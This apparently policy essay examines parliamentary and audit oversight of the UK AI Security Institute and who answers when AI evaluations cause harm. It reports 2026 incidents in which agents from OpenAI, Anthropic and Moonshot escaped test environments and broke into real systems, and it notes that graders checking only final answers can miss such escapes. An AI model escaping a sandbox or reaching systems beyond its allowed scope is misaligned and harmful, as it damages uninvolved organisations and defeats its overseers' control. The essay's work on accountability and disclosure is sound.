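AISI is an ordinary part of a ministry, DSIT, so the usual checks on ministries apply to it. DSIT's most senior official must answer for the ministry's spending before the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, audits DSIT's accounts and can investigate whether any part of the ministry gives value for money. Anyone can ask DSIT for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, although it can refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The act does not apply to private suppliers, and Parliament exempted ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers,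 when it created the agency.

Parliamentary scrutiny has concentrated on access to models. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI could not get some developers' models before release. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons. In September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, the institute's director explained the situation to a committee chair. A committee can't make a company share its model, but a minister may find a public refusal harder to ignore.

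The National Audit Office's 2024 report on AI covered government departments' own use of the technology. Auditors studying AISI would have to ask what the country gets for about £66 million a year. They would learn less from the number of models tested than from how many serious weaknesses AISI found that developers had missed, and how many of those the developers fixed before release. AISI could give auditors these figures in confidence.

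Published contracts help Parliament only if they appear in time. The award notice for the evaluation fund that Smarter Society ran came out six months after the contract ended, so nobody could have used it to question the spending while the fund was running. Departments can also redact published contracts to protect personal details and commercial secrets. Some redactions are reasonable, but if they hide what a supplier had to deliver, readers can't check whether it did.

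### When a test causes harm

Evaluations are meant to reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt. In 2026, several models got out of their test environments during testing and reached real systems, which raised the question of who is responsible when a test itself does damage.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. METR, one of AISI's earliest partners, published its own investigation in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

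Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had set up the evaluations incorrectly and that the incidents went back to April. The public therefore did not know about them for up to three months.

In both cases the developer was testing its own model, so responsibility is relatively clear. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, blamed OpenAI. He accused it of redacting important details from its account and called it "reckless" for continuing to test after it noticed rogue behaviour, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He sent the company 16 questions and asked for documents by 1 October. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* reports that OpenAI replied that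 it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what it had learned.

Both descriptions could be true, because a detailed report can still leave out the passage that matters most. Readers can't judge this, but someone with access to the full text could. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they needed to assess its models. In August the Republican senator Jim Banks had already sent the Treasury questions about federal oversight of unreleased models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

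Responsibility is harder to assign when an outsider runs the test. Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet while a third party was measuring its performance. He quoted a researcher who blamed the model, saying it would pursue a goal by any means and lacked the safeguards to prevent this. The July assessment by AISI and CAISI had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had released a model with weak safeguards, but whoever ran the August test controlled the environment that failed to contain it.

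Suppose a public institute hires a security firm to test an unreleased model, and the model gets into a stranger's computer. The firm should answer for leaving a route to the internet open in the environment it built. The developer should answer if it knew that the model tended to escape and did not warn anyone. The institute should answer if it approved the plan without checking it. A firm like Irregular, which has worked for AISI and for developers, might have to follow different reporting rules for each client, so the contract should state who must stop the test and who must tell the victim.

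A company whose servers the model entered has no contract with the government, the developer or the tester. A public contract can require a supplier to correct poor work for the government, but it does not compensate that company. To get compensation, the company would have to go to court and prove who was at fault. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's and the tester's records.

Those records have to show what the model did at every step. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that a test of whether an agent can book a flight may check only that the booking is correct. The agent could have made a serious mistake along the way and still pass. Similarly, a tester who keeps only the final score might not discover that the model left the test environment to find the answer.

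By September these incidents had led to more promises than rules. In the White House accord, companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but the administration has not explained how it will monitor this. OpenAI called for national rules on testing and incident reporting. In an open letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), many nonprofits argued that companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents and asked for compulsory independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, sells evaluations to the EU's AI Office and could get more work if audits became compulsory. Even so, the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases both support the letter's argument.

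### What could be published safely

Some findings have to stay secret. A full description of how testers got past a filter would let others do the same until the developer fixed it. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, and details of a biological or chemical weapon may never be safe to release. Developers also have real trade secrets.

These reasons do not justify so much secrecy around the American testing framework. CBS News reported that, as of September, neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even say whether one had taken place. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". If companies can safely disclose a review when it suits them, the government could do so for every model.

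A simple timetable could separate what is dangerous from what is merely awkward:

| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| The supplier, the sum and the question it has to answer | When the contract begins |
| Which model the institute tested and how long it had | When the developer releases the model |
| The general finding and whether the developer acted on it | After the repair, or after a fixed period |
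| The method of attack, the test questions and any weapons details | Never in public, but open to legislators with security clearance |

DSIT already publishes most of the first row, and this does not seem to have harmed AISI's work. The third row is harder to publish, because attackers who read that a developer has ignored a weakness learn that it is still there, even if they are not told how to use it. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker about 90 days before they publish. An institute could do the same and extend the period if the danger was severe, provided that an official had to sign each extension and a legislative committee could ask why.

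Developers might respond by giving access to fewer models, which is a serious objection while access is voluntary. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents listing weaknesses that AISI found in their models, so they evidently accept some disclosure. They would be more likely to accept a short standard statement for every model than a report with unpredictable content. If a developer still refused, the institute could publish the refusal, as the Commons committee asked in 2024.
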